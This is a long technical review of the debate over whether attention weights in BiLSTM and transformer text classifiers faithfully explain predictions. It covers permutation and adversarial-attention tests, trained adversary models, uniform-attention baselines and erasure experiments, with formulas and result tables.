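One solution is to build cases in which the right answer is known. In 2021, Neely and colleagues accepted rank correlation as a test if there is a true ranking to compare with. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) takes such cases from grammar, using annotated sentences in which the form of a verb depends on its subject.

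Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used false statements to test explanations. In one example, a model has learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, but it reads a passage that places the club in Ankara. If it answers "Ankara", the answer must have come from the passage, and a good explanation should highlight that word. In other cases the model reads two passages with different false answers, and its answer shows which passage it used.

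The tests covered five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each method's score was 1 divided by the answer word's position in its importance ranking, so tenth place scored 0.1. With two conflicting passages, integrated gradients averaged 0.44, while attention from the most influential head in the last layer averaged 0.16. The best method, which averaged 0.53, also used attention weights. It took them from the head, in any layer, that did most to favour the model's answer over the rival answer. This method had the advantage of being given both candidate answers in advance, but the gap still shows that a bad result for one set of attention weights in a transformer need not hold for another.

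In the same experiments, some of the disagreement did involve error. With two long passages, integrated gradients and masking one word at a time tended to favour the later passage, while both attention methods tended to favour the earlier one. They did so even when the model had taken its answer from the other passage. Sun and colleagues could detect these opposite biases only because they knew where each answer came from, and a correlation between methods could not have revealed them. However, their test covers only short answers copied from a single place, and it identifies one word or passage without ranking the rest.

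### What low agreement can and cannot show

Low agreement can show that attention is a poor substitute for a particular importance measure, as it was in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM models. This is useful to know because many readers of heatmaps assume the shading roughly indicates how much deleting each word would change the output.

Low agreement cannot show by itself that attention misrepresents the model. The argument that it does is moderately strong for BiLSTM sentiment classifiers, because several other methods agree with one another but not with attention. However, those methods all estimate the effect of changing or removing words, so attention may reflect something else. The argument is weak for DistilBERT, since almost every method would fail the same test.

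High agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either. Mohankumar and colleagues reported that a modified LSTM raised the correlation between attention and gradients by a relative average of 65%, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training objective. Such training can make explanations more consistent, but the methods could still fail in the same way, as gradients and leave-one-out do with "superb" and "wonderful".

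## Can attention be rearranged after training without changing the prediction?

Jain and Wallace's second argument tests attention without an outside measure of importance. They replaced the attention weights in a trained model and kept everything else fixed. They reasoned that if a heatmap explains a prediction, a very different heatmap should come with a different prediction, and that if the prediction stays the same, the old heatmap is no better an explanation than the new one. In BiLSTM models the prediction often stayed the same, both when they shuffled the weights at random and when they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals.

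### Shuffling the weights

In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace first ran the model on a text to get its hidden states and attention weights. They then randomly shuffled the weights across positions, recomputed the weighted sum of the unchanged hidden states, and passed it to the classifier. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median total variation distance (TVD) from the original output.

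Shuffling the attention weights leaves them as concentrated as before. If one word in a long review had a weight of 0.8, some word still has that weight afterwards, but almost always a different one.

"Attention is not Explanation" opens with the example of a film review that ends in complaints, including "what a waste of time". The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and "waste" receives the largest attention weight. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

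For each dataset, Jain and Wallace plot every text's largest attention weight against its median change in prediction, rather than reporting averages. Many texts had a large top weight but a small change. A reader looking at heatmaps of these texts would have concluded that one or two words decided the prediction, yet moving the weight to other words made little difference.

In some cases, disturbing the weights did change the output, such as when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter later pointed out that it was also hard to shuffle the weights for the CNN questions without changing the output.

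### Searching for the most different weights

The second test looks for adversarial attention, weights as far as possible from the originals that leave the prediction almost unchanged. For each text, Jain and Wallace looked for a set of $k$ alternatives $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ to the original weights $\hat{\alpha}$:

$$\max_{\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}] + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}]$$

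$$\text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big[\hat{y}(x, \alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat{y}(x, \hat{\alpha})\big] \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The first sum favors alternatives far from the original weights, and the second favors alternatives far from each other, so that the search doesn't return the same one $k$ times. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes in probability across many possible answers can add up to a large TVD.

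In practice they replaced the strict limit with a penalty for exceeding it, multiplied by 500, and optimised the weights with a standard gradient method. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, but it should be a minus because the objective is being maximised.) The measure for each text is the largest JSD among alternatives that stay within the tolerance.

For the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace concluded that either heatmap would mislead, because "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Their appendix gives one example from each of eight datasets, and the output changes in these examples are between 0.001 and 0.006.

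Across the datasets, the search often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum of 0.69, so the old and new heatmaps had almost no highlighted words in common. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the original attention was concentrated on a single word, and every dataset contained texts with both a high top weight and a very different alternative set of weights. Results were generally similar for the scaled dot-product scoring function that transformers use.

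Diabetes was again the exception. The largest JSD tended to be low for texts the model labelled positive and high for those it labelled negative.

### Why such weights exist

Much of this follows from the arithmetic of the final step. As in the toy review, each position contributes its attention weight times a score $s_t$, whose sign depends on which class the hidden state favours:

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

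Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, call $s_t$ a polarity score. It is different from the score $e_t$, which the model uses to compute the attention weights. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, write the same decomposition for the type of classifier that Wiegreffe and Pinter used. The prediction depends on the weights only through the weighted average of the scores $s_t$, so any weights that give the same weighted average give exactly the same prediction.

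Take three positions with scores of 3, 1 and −1. Attention weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give

$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 1.5$$

and weights of 0.26, 0.73 and 0.01 give

$$0.26 \times 3 + 0.73 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-1) = 1.5$$

The probability is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$ in both cases, but the first word is shaded most heavily in one heatmap and the second word in the other.

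These two are points on a line of solutions. If the third weight is $c$, the other two must be $0.25 + c$ and $0.75 - 2c$, and any $c$ between 0 and 0.375 works. With $T$ positions, the $T$ weights must sum to 1 and keep the weighted score the same. These two conditions typically leave $T - 2$ free dimensions, which is 17 for an average SST sentence and 177 for an average IMDB review. With $C$ classes, each position has $C$ scores, and alternative weights must preserve $C - 1$ differences between the weighted averages of those scores, which typically leaves $T - C$ free dimensions.

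Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same point without the geometry. For an average IMDB review, the model combines 179 numbers into one, and Jain and Wallace could choose new attention weights for each review separately, so it was unsurprising that they found different weights that left the prediction unchanged.

Alternatives therefore almost certainly exist, and their existence reveals very little about any particular trained model. How much they can differ from the original weights is more informative, and depends on the scores. In the three-word example, no exact alternative has a JSD above 0.17. A long text offers many more options. The search only has to find two positions that receive little attention, one with a score above the original average and one with a score below it. All the attention can then move to those two positions, in the proportions that reproduce the average exactly.

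The tolerance of 0.01 makes this easier still, because it applies to the probability rather than the score. At a probability of 0.5, a change of 0.01 corresponds to a change of only 0.04 in the score. At 0.01, as in the film review, the score is about −4.6, and it can rise to −3.9 or fall without limit without moving the probability by more than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter's example from IMDB, a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", had a probability above 0.998 under every set of weights they displayed. At 0.998, the score could drop from 6.2 to 4.4 before the probability changed by 0.01. Accurate sentiment classifiers make many confident predictions, and these leave a lot of room for different weights.

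### Why shuffling often does so little

Free dimensions explain why a search can find alternatives, but not why a random shuffle can also leave the prediction unchanged. To see why it can, suppose the weights change from $\alpha$ to $\alpha'$. Some positions gain weight and others lose it. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so the total gain equals the total loss. This amount is the TVD between the two sets, $\delta = \text{TVD}(\alpha, \alpha')$.

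The weight that arrives adds at most $\delta \cdot \max_t s_t$ to the average score, and the weight that leaves takes away at least $\delta \cdot \min_t s_t$. The same argument with the roles reversed limits a fall in the score. Therefore

$$\Big|\sum_t \alpha'_t s_t - \sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big| \;\le\; \delta \,\big(\max_t s_t - \min_t s_t\big)$$

The score changes by at most the share of attention that moves, $\delta$, times the range of the position scores. If all the scores in a review lie within 1 of each other and a shuffle moves 60% of the attention, the average score changes by no more than 0.6. An average score of −4.6 would stay between −5.2 and −4.0, and the probability, initially 0.010, would stay between 0.005 and 0.018. A wide range allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. In the three-word example, $\delta$ is 0.48 and the range is 4, so the score could have changed by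 as much as 1.92, but it did not change.

Over all possible shuffles, each position receives an average weight of $1/T$, so the average shuffled score is the unweighted mean of the $s_t$. Shuffling has little effect when the original score is close to that mean and the position scores don't vary much around it.

This leads to a different reading of the film review from Jain and Wallace's. A median change of 0.006 means that at least half of the shuffles left the probability between about 0.004 and 0.016, or a score between −5.5 and −4.1. If the ordinary words in the review had scores near 0, most shuffles would have moved the probability towards 0.5. So a typical position in this review must have had a strongly negative score.

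That is quite possible in a BiLSTM. The word "was" appears twice in the review, both times before "waste", so the half of the encoder that reads from right to left has already processed "waste" when it reaches either "was". The hidden state at "was" may therefore contain the effect of "waste". If so, attention to "was" would not indicate a different reason for the prediction, although a heatmap that shades "was" would still mislead a reader.

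Results from the simpler averaging encoder give this account some support. In that encoder, the representation of "was" contains no information from "waste", so position scores should differ more within a text. Jain and Wallace report better results for attention with this encoder.

The diabetes result fits as well. Suppose a discharge summary has 1,858 words, with a score of 6 for one telltale word and −2 for every other word. The model puts 0.9 of its attention on the telltale word, so the average score is 5.2 and the probability of diabetes is 0.995. A shuffle almost always moves the large weight to another word, which lowers the average score to about −2 and the probability to 0.12. The adversarial search can't move much attention either, because every other word lowers the average. At least 0.77 of the attention has to stay on the telltale word to keep the probability within 0.01 of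 its original value, which limits the JSD to about 0.12.

Without the telltale word, all the remaining words have a score of −2, so the model predicts "no diabetes" whatever the weights are, and the search can reach a JSD close to 0.69. Real summaries are messier, and some mention the condition several times, but Jain and Wallace observed the same pattern. It also suggests that the negative cases are a poor test of attention, because the model predicts "no diabetes" based on the absence of telltale words, which a heatmap can't highlight.

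For the CNN questions, the range of the scores probably matters more than the number of free dimensions. The answer is one of the names in the article, and hidden states at different names presumably support different answers, so shifting the attention at random also changes the answer.

### Are the alternatives really different explanations?

Some alternative heatmaps differ less in meaning than their JSD suggests. In one bAbI example, the story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The original attention is mainly on the second "garden". The adversarial weights move it to the first, and the output changes by 0.003.

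*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the first "garden" as irrelevant to the question because it is where John went. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the result unsurprising. A hidden state usually depends noticeably on the word at its own position, so both "garden" states support the answer "garden". Both readings are fair, since the new heatmap highlights the correct answer but in a sentence that isn't evidence for it.

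Sentiment classification has a similar problem, because a review can contain redundant evidence, like "superb" and "wonderful" in the earlier example. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, call this causal overdetermination and say it may be harmless in text classification. A heatmap that highlights "superb" and one that highlights "wonderful" are both reasonable, even if they don't overlap. A high JSD doesn't distinguish this case from one in which attention has moved to a word irrelevant to the verdict.

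### Would the model ever produce these weights?

A trained model computes its attention weights with the same parameters for every text, so the weights for one text cannot be set independently of the others. Changing the parameters so that "was" received most of the attention in one review would also change the attention in thousands of other reviews. Both of Jain and Wallace's tests leave the parameters unchanged and replace the attention weights directly, one text at a time.

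Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection was that training fits the attention layer and the rest of the network to each other, so detaching the weights from the layer that computes them breaks the link that made people treat attention as an explanation. They argued that Jain and Wallace had found adversarial weights but not an adversarial model that produces them, so the weights could not count as equally good explanations. Snell and colleagues treated attention weights as free variables when approximating how attention is learned, and they listed this as one of two key assumptions that limit their approximation.

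Jain and Wallace conceded part of this in the final version of their paper, accepting that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the model's own attention parameters, so the model might never produce them. The shuffling test has the same problem, since nothing suggests that a trained attention layer would produce a random rearrangement of its usual weights.

The tests still support the narrower conclusion that, given the hidden states, the last step of these classifiers often gives nearly the same output for very different attention weights. A reader who sees "waste" shaded dark in a heatmap therefore cannot infer that the prediction would have changed if the model had attended to something else. This limit holds whether or not the model could have produced the other weights. But it concerns only the step after the weights have been computed. It doesn't show that the model's weights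 were arbitrary, or that a model with consistently different attention would make the same predictions. Showing the latter would require training such a model.

Jain later accepted more of the criticism. In a reply summarised in Jain and Wiegreffe's 2023 joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain agreed that researchers should study the attention model rather than the heatmap, and asked why, in that case, papers print heatmaps for a handful of examples. Jain also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, a point relevant to the dispute over whether an explanation must be exclusive, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used.

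## Can a model be trained to make the same predictions with different attention?

A model can be trained to make nearly the same predictions with different attention, but only to a limited extent. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained BiLSTM classifiers that closely copied another model's predictions while moving, on average, more than half of its attention to other positions. These classifiers could not move attention as far as Jain and Wallace's search had without changing the predictions more.

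Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace chose their adversarial weights separately for each text, so the weights might not come from any model. To address this, they trained whole models. They also objected that the earlier paper had no baseline. Two ordinary models trained on the same data differ somewhat in their attention, and without knowing how much, nobody could tell how unusual the adversarial weights were.

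Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and applied them to six of the two-class datasets, leaving out the drug-reaction tweets because some were no longer available. In a conference talk, they linked the tests to three requirements for a faithful explanation. The model should need attention to perform well, the attention weights should be hard to change without changing predictions, and the weights should still be useful outside the network that produced them.

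### Does the model need attention at all?

For the uniform test, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each classifier with the attention weight at each of the $T$ positions fixed at $1/T$. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive texts it finds.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, used the same datasets but trained models with ordinary attention and switched to uniform weights only afterwards. The last column of the table shows how much F1 fell as a result.

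| Dataset | F1, learned attention | F1, uniform attention during training | Loss | Loss when uniform weights come after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | F1 falls to 0 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

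On the two news datasets, models trained without learned attention perform almost as well as models trained with it. On 20 Newsgroups, the difference is equivalent to roughly three more errors in 334 posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets from their later tests, but kept SST, which they considered borderline. In their view, Jain and Wallace's rearranged weights are not evidence against attention as an explanation on tasks where learned attention barely improves performance.

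The last column complicates this argument. On 20 Newsgroups, a model trained with uniform weights loses 0.008, while a model that learned its own weights loses 0.098 when they are removed. The two sets of models are not identical, since Tutek and Šnajder used slightly larger hidden states, but the gap is wide. This supports the objection that the parts of a network adapt to each other during training, so replacing one part afterwards tests a damaged model. But it also shows that a model can come to depend on attention it could have done without. Someone with a finished 20 Newsgroups classifier could still reasonably ask whether its heatmaps mean anything, and dropping the dataset doesn't answer that question.

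### How much does attention vary between training runs?

Training starts from random parameter values, so repeated runs produce different models. To see how much this alone changes attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points and measured the JSD between each one's attention weights and the original model's.

The weights were surprisingly stable across retraining runs on SST. On Diabetes, they varied a lot for patients without the diagnosis, presumably because these patients' summaries contain no telltale words that would get high weights in training. Jain and Wallace's search found very different weights for these summaries, but that seems less impressive given that ordinary retraining can also produce quite different ones.

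However, if a new random start leads to the same prediction with a different heatmap, the explanation a user sees depends partly on chance. Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledged in their 2023 talk that high variation between runs is one possible reason not to treat attention as faithful.

### Training an adversary

In the fourth test, an adversarial model $a$ learns from the predictions of the base model $b$ instead of from the correct labels. For each text $i$, its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

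$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}_a^{(i)}, \hat{y}_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda \, \text{KL}\big(\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big)$$

The TVD term penalises the adversary for predicting something different from the base model. The KL term, the same divergence that appears inside the JSD, rewards it for attending to different positions. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the KL term relative to the TVD term. With $\lambda = 0.001$, raising the KL by 1 offsets an increase of at most 0.001 in the TVD.

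In the toy review "a dull film", swapping the weights of "a" and "dull" gives a KL of 1.16, which lowers the loss by only about 0.0012 at that rate. The swap also changes the prediction by 0.46, so training would not produce it if the rest of the model were fixed. But the adversary has its own encoder, which is trained too. If that encoder learned to carry the effect of "dull" into the hidden state at "a", the model could attend to "a" and still give the review a low score.

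Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, the adversary has to use a single set of parameters for all texts, but it can change the hidden states, which the search left fixed.

For each dataset, the next table gives the adversary with the best F1 among those whose average JSD from the base model was above 0.4. The values of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0008. The "plain copy" columns come from models trained with $\lambda = 0$, which were trained to match the predictions but not to change the attention. The share of attention moved is a lower limit, because the JSD is at most 0.69 times that share.

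| Dataset | F1, base | F1, adversary | TVD | JSD | Attention moved, at least | TVD, plain copy | JSD, plain copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 59% | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 | 69% | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 | 74% | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 | 58% | 0.011 | 0.043 |

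These adversaries classify about as well as the base models. Their F1 scores are slightly inflated because Wiegreffe and Pinter picked the best model using test results, but the comparison with the plain copies doesn't depend much on that. Even the plain copies, which weren't trained to change their attention, had a TVD between 0.008 and 0.032. Moving most of the attention elsewhere added only 0.003 to 0.009. This is the reply's strongest evidence for Jain and Wallace, because it provides working models with different attention and nearly the same predictions, which their own experiments lacked.

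### Reading the trade-off curves

Larger values of $\lambda$ move the attention further from the original model's and make the predictions match the original's less closely. Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted this trade-off for each dataset, with JSD on the horizontal axis, TVD on the vertical axis and one point for each $\lambda$. If the curve stays flat until JSD is high, attention can change a lot before the predictions do. That is evidence against attention as a faithful explanation, while a curve that rises early is evidence in its favour.

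On IMDB, the TVD was 0.014 at a JSD of 0.405, 0.022 at 0.615 and 0.038 at 0.691. On Diabetes, it was 0.015 at a JSD of 0.409, 0.051 at 0.646 and 0.067 at 0.693. Both curves are nearly flat at first and then rise, more steeply on Diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But Jain and Wallace's text-by-text results lay well below the curves, with smaller changes in prediction than any trained model produced at a similar JSD. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore called the earlier results a considerable exaggeration.

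SST shows hardly any trade-off between changing the attention and keeping the predictions the same. When $\lambda$ rose by 1%, from 0.00052 to 0.000525, the JSD jumped from 0.150 to 0.514 and the TVD stayed at 0.036. Each point comes from a single training run, so the jump may be partly due to chance, but it suggests that training can produce very different attention patterns that work equally well.

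Jain and Wiegreffe later noted that the differences in prediction are small throughout, so even a steep curve might not support attention as an explanation. This reading fits IMDB better than Diabetes. The Diabetes adversary with an average TVD of 0.067 had an F1 of only 0.645, compared with 0.775 for the base model. Only 319 of the 1,614 test patients have the diagnosis, so if all the change fell on them, their predicted probabilities would have moved by 0.34 on average.

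Wiegreffe and Pinter's separate curve for those patients does climb early. Jain and Wallace's search had also worked poorly for them, so both methods suggest that attention is hard to replace when a few telltale words determine the prediction.

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) repeated the training on all seven two-class datasets. Their AG News adversary reached a JSD of 0.664 with a TVD of only 0.009, as one would expect on a task where uniform attention works almost as well as learned attention. On the drug-reaction tweets, the JSD reached only 0.194.

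They also tried the method on the bAbI questions and the SNLI sentence pairs, but it did not produce different attention. They give few details, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that no adversary exists. Still, almost all the evidence that adversaries can be trained for these BiLSTM models comes from two-class tasks with a single input text.

### Where does the adversary keep its information?

A model that attends to different positions but makes the same predictions may be using other evidence in the text, or it may have moved the same evidence to other hidden states. Meister and colleagues compared two ways of building such an adversary, which bear on this question. They either started from the base model's parameters and optimised for different attention, or trained a new model with the same goal.

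On IMDB, the attention in both versions had a JSD of 0.67 from the base model's. The version with the inherited parameters had an accuracy of 0.76, while the new model matched the base model's 0.90. The pattern was the same on 20 Newsgroups (0.78 with the inherited parameters and 0.91 for the new model) and SST (0.76 and 0.82), and for a small two-layer transformer. Meister and colleagues concluded that the new model probably redistributes information across its hidden states.

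Wen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They estimated the mutual information between hidden states and the model's output, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. They made a separate estimate for the most-attended position in each text, the second most-attended and so on, and checked whether positions with more attention also carried more information. In ordinary BiLSTM models, the rankings by attention and by information agreed closely, with an average of 0.92 on a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top positions. Adversarial training lowered this figure by only 0.02 to 0.09. The adversary's attention had moved, but it still went to the hidden states that carried the most information about the output.

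So the adversary may well base its predictions on the same words as the original model but read them at other positions. Its heatmap would then mislead anyone who takes the shading to refer to words, even though the weights correctly show which hidden states the adversary uses. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) also found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that low attention on a word does not show that a model ignores it.

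### Using attention to guide a simpler model

In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They took a simple classifier like Jain and Wallace's averaging model, in which no word affects another's hidden state, and gave it uniform weights, weights from the base BiLSTM or weights from an adversary. These weights stayed fixed during training and testing. For comparison, they also let the classifier learn its own weights. The table shows the classifier's F1 in each case.

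| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, although the differences on SST were tiny. On IMDB, the simple model with the BiLSTM's weights matched the full BiLSTM's score of 0.902. Arbitrary weights would be unlikely to produce these results. The BiLSTM's weights evidently pick out words that help predict the label even for a model that sees each word in isolation.

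The adversaries' weights did much worse on three of the four datasets. These adversaries all used $\lambda = 0.001$, so their attention was further from the base model's than in the earlier table, with JSDs between 0.58 and 0.65. On SST and IMDB, the adversaries still classified well, with F1 scores of 0.815 and 0.905, but the simple model did far worse with their weights than with uniform weights.

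The Diabetes result is less clear. That adversary's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690, so it was a worse model to begin with. Its weights still beat uniform weights by 0.1, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's description of adversarial weights as usually "completely incapable" of providing useful guidance is too strong here.

### The Anaemia exception

On Anaemia, the adversary's weights guided the simple model as well as the base model's did (0.932 and 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that the positive cases, which are the majority, contain a few telltale words that an adversary can't easily avoid. The adversary's weights therefore stayed closer to the base model's at $\lambda = 0.001$, with a JSD of 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets.

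This is probably not the whole explanation. A JSD of 0.58 still means that at least 83% of the attention moved, compared with at least 90% on SST, where the adversary's weights were nearly useless. A long discharge summary may mention the relevant condition several times, and the adversary may have moved its attention from one mention to another. Nobody seems to have checked this. It would fit a point Tutek and Šnajder made after running the adversarial training themselves, that without knowing which explanations would be reasonable for a text, one can't tell whether a high JSD indicates a misleading explanation or just a different good one.

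The Anaemia results are a problem for the reply. Wiegreffe and Pinter had proposed that truly alternative attention weights should be equally useful as guides. The Anaemia adversary's weights meet that standard, and the adversary's own F1 of 0.938 equals the base model's.

### Does usefulness to another model show faithfulness?

Good results in the guide test show that the highlighted words are related to the correct label, but not that the attention weights faithfully explain how the BiLSTM reached its prediction. A highly weighted word may be informative even if the hidden state at its position mostly carries evidence from neighbouring words.

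Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these heatmaps, because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, but none of them would reflect the model's reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple classifier could likewise do better with attention weights that don't reflect the original model's reasoning.

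The weights might also reveal the label without reflecting which words are important. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, argue that attention weights can carry extra information that later parts of a model use. Suppose a BiLSTM always attended to a comma in positive reviews and to a full stop in negative ones. The simple model could then classify reviews perfectly from punctuation alone. Reading the whole review before computing the weights doesn't seem to guarantee this, since the IMDB adversary did so too and its weights were still poor guides. But the guide test can't rule out that the base model's weights reveal the label this way.

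Poor results are also ambiguous. If the adversary carries the effect of "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and attends there, its weights direct the simple model to the bare word "was", which carries almost no information about the film. The simple model would do badly even if those weights described the adversary's own final step perfectly. The test therefore favours attention that falls on informative words, which is useful in a heatmap, but an adversary can attend to uninformative words without being any less faithful to its own computation.

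### Does a trained adversary disprove faithfulness?

An adversary is a separate model that may reach the same predictions in a different way. If "superb" and "wonderful" usually appear together in positive reviews, one classifier could learn to depend on the first word and another on the second. Their attention heatmaps would differ, but each could be faithful to its own classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a "model assumption" that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, one pair of models with matching predictions and different heatmaps is enough to show that attention is unfaithful as a method. They list it as one of three assumptions behind existing tests and leave whether it is true to later work. It seems doubtful for neural networks, and the new model in Meister and colleagues' experiment, with its rearranged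 hidden states, is a plausible counterexample.

Tutek and Šnajder raised another concern, which suggests that the test may make attention look more faithful than it is. They believed that requiring the adversary to copy the base model's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and therefore towards similar attention. A model trained on the correct labels, with the same reward for attending elsewhere, might shift its attention further without losing accuracy. They drew few conclusions from the experiment.

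*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes the existence of trained adversaries as a sign that attention is not always a faithful explanation. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter's plain-language summary of their work, emphasises instead that adversarial attention weights are not necessarily as common as others had claimed. Both statements are consistent with the results. On SST, attention could vary almost freely without changing the predictions, while on the diabetes data even a trained adversary could not attend elsewhere without changing its predictions. Anyone who wants to use a heatmap from a particular classifier would have to run the test on that classifier's own data, and even a reassuring result would not show whether the prediction depended on the shaded words or only on the hidden states at their positions.

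## Do the most-attended positions drive the decision, and do they stand for words?

People who read an attention heatmap tend to assume that the most-attended position had the most influence on the decision, and that this influence came from the word printed there. Serrano and Smith tested only the first assumption. They set some of the attention weights in trained classifiers to zero and checked whether the decision changed.

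The encoder processes the whole text before the attention layer runs, so these erasure tests show only whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly. Serrano and Smith considered this the lowest reasonable standard for attention. Attention ranked the states better than chance, but usually worse than gradients did.

### Removing one position

To remove position $r$, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and rescaled the others so that they summed to 1 again:

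$$\alpha'_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_r} \qquad (t \neq r)$$

Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, and the classifier would receive vectors unlike any in its training.

They used four datasets. Yahoo Answers contains questions on ten topics. The other three contain reviews, which the models sort by rating into ten classes for IMDB and five for Amazon and Yelp. These tasks are harder than sorting reviews into positive and negative, and the models with recurrent encoders chose the right rating for only 49% to 63% of reviews. These errors don't invalidate the tests, because an explanation can be faithful to a wrong decision.

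Half of the models were hierarchical, meaning they used attention over the words of each sentence to build a sentence vector, then attention over the sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer, so a "position" in these models is a whole sentence. The other models were flat, with one attention layer over all the words in the document. Each design came in three versions: one with a recurrent encoder much like a BiLSTM, one with a convolutional encoder that combines each word with at most two neighbours on either side, and one with no encoder. Across the four datasets, this made 24 models.

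For each document, they removed the most-attended position and, separately, another position chosen at random. The table shows how often each removal flipped the decision in the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders.

| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Neither removal flips | Only the top position flips | Only the random position flips | Both flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 89.6% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
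| IMDB | 16.2 | 84.2% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 87.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 87.7% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

When exactly one of the two removals flipped the decision, it was the top position in 74% to 90% of cases. In the flat recurrent models the range was 94% to 99%. Attention therefore says something about influence. But a random position is a weak opponent. In a two-class model, removing a hidden state with position score $s_r$ changes the average score by

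$$\alpha_r \,(\bar{s}_{\text{rest}} - s_r)$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{rest}}$ is the weighted average score of the remaining positions. As with leave-one-out in the averaging encoder, a tiny weight nearly always means a tiny effect, and in a flat model a random word out of several hundred usually has a tiny weight.

More surprisingly, removing the most-attended position usually did not change the model's decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is because the evidence is often spread over a document. For example, several sentences in a question may each be enough to show that it is about sports.

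They also measured the JSD between the outputs before and after each removal. In the vast majority of documents, removing the top position changed the output more than removing the random one. Most of the exceptions were near-ties, in which the two positions had similar weights. Yet even when the top position had 0.4 more weight than the random one, the difference between the two effects was often close to zero. By the formula above, removing a heavy weight has little effect on the score only if $s_r$ is close to $\bar{s}_{\text{rest}}$, which means that the top hidden state favours the same class about as strongly as the others do. (Very confident predictions can also hide a change in the score, as they did in Jain and Wallace's tests.)

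### Removing positions until the decision flips

If attention ranks the hidden states well, removing the few at the top should be enough to flip the decision. Serrano and Smith removed positions one at a time, from the top of the ranking down, until the decision flipped. Ideally they would have compared the result with the smallest set of positions whose removal flips the decision, but finding that set would mean trying every possible combination. They compared attention with three other orderings instead:

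- a random order
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, from highest to lowest
- the product of this gradient and the attention weight

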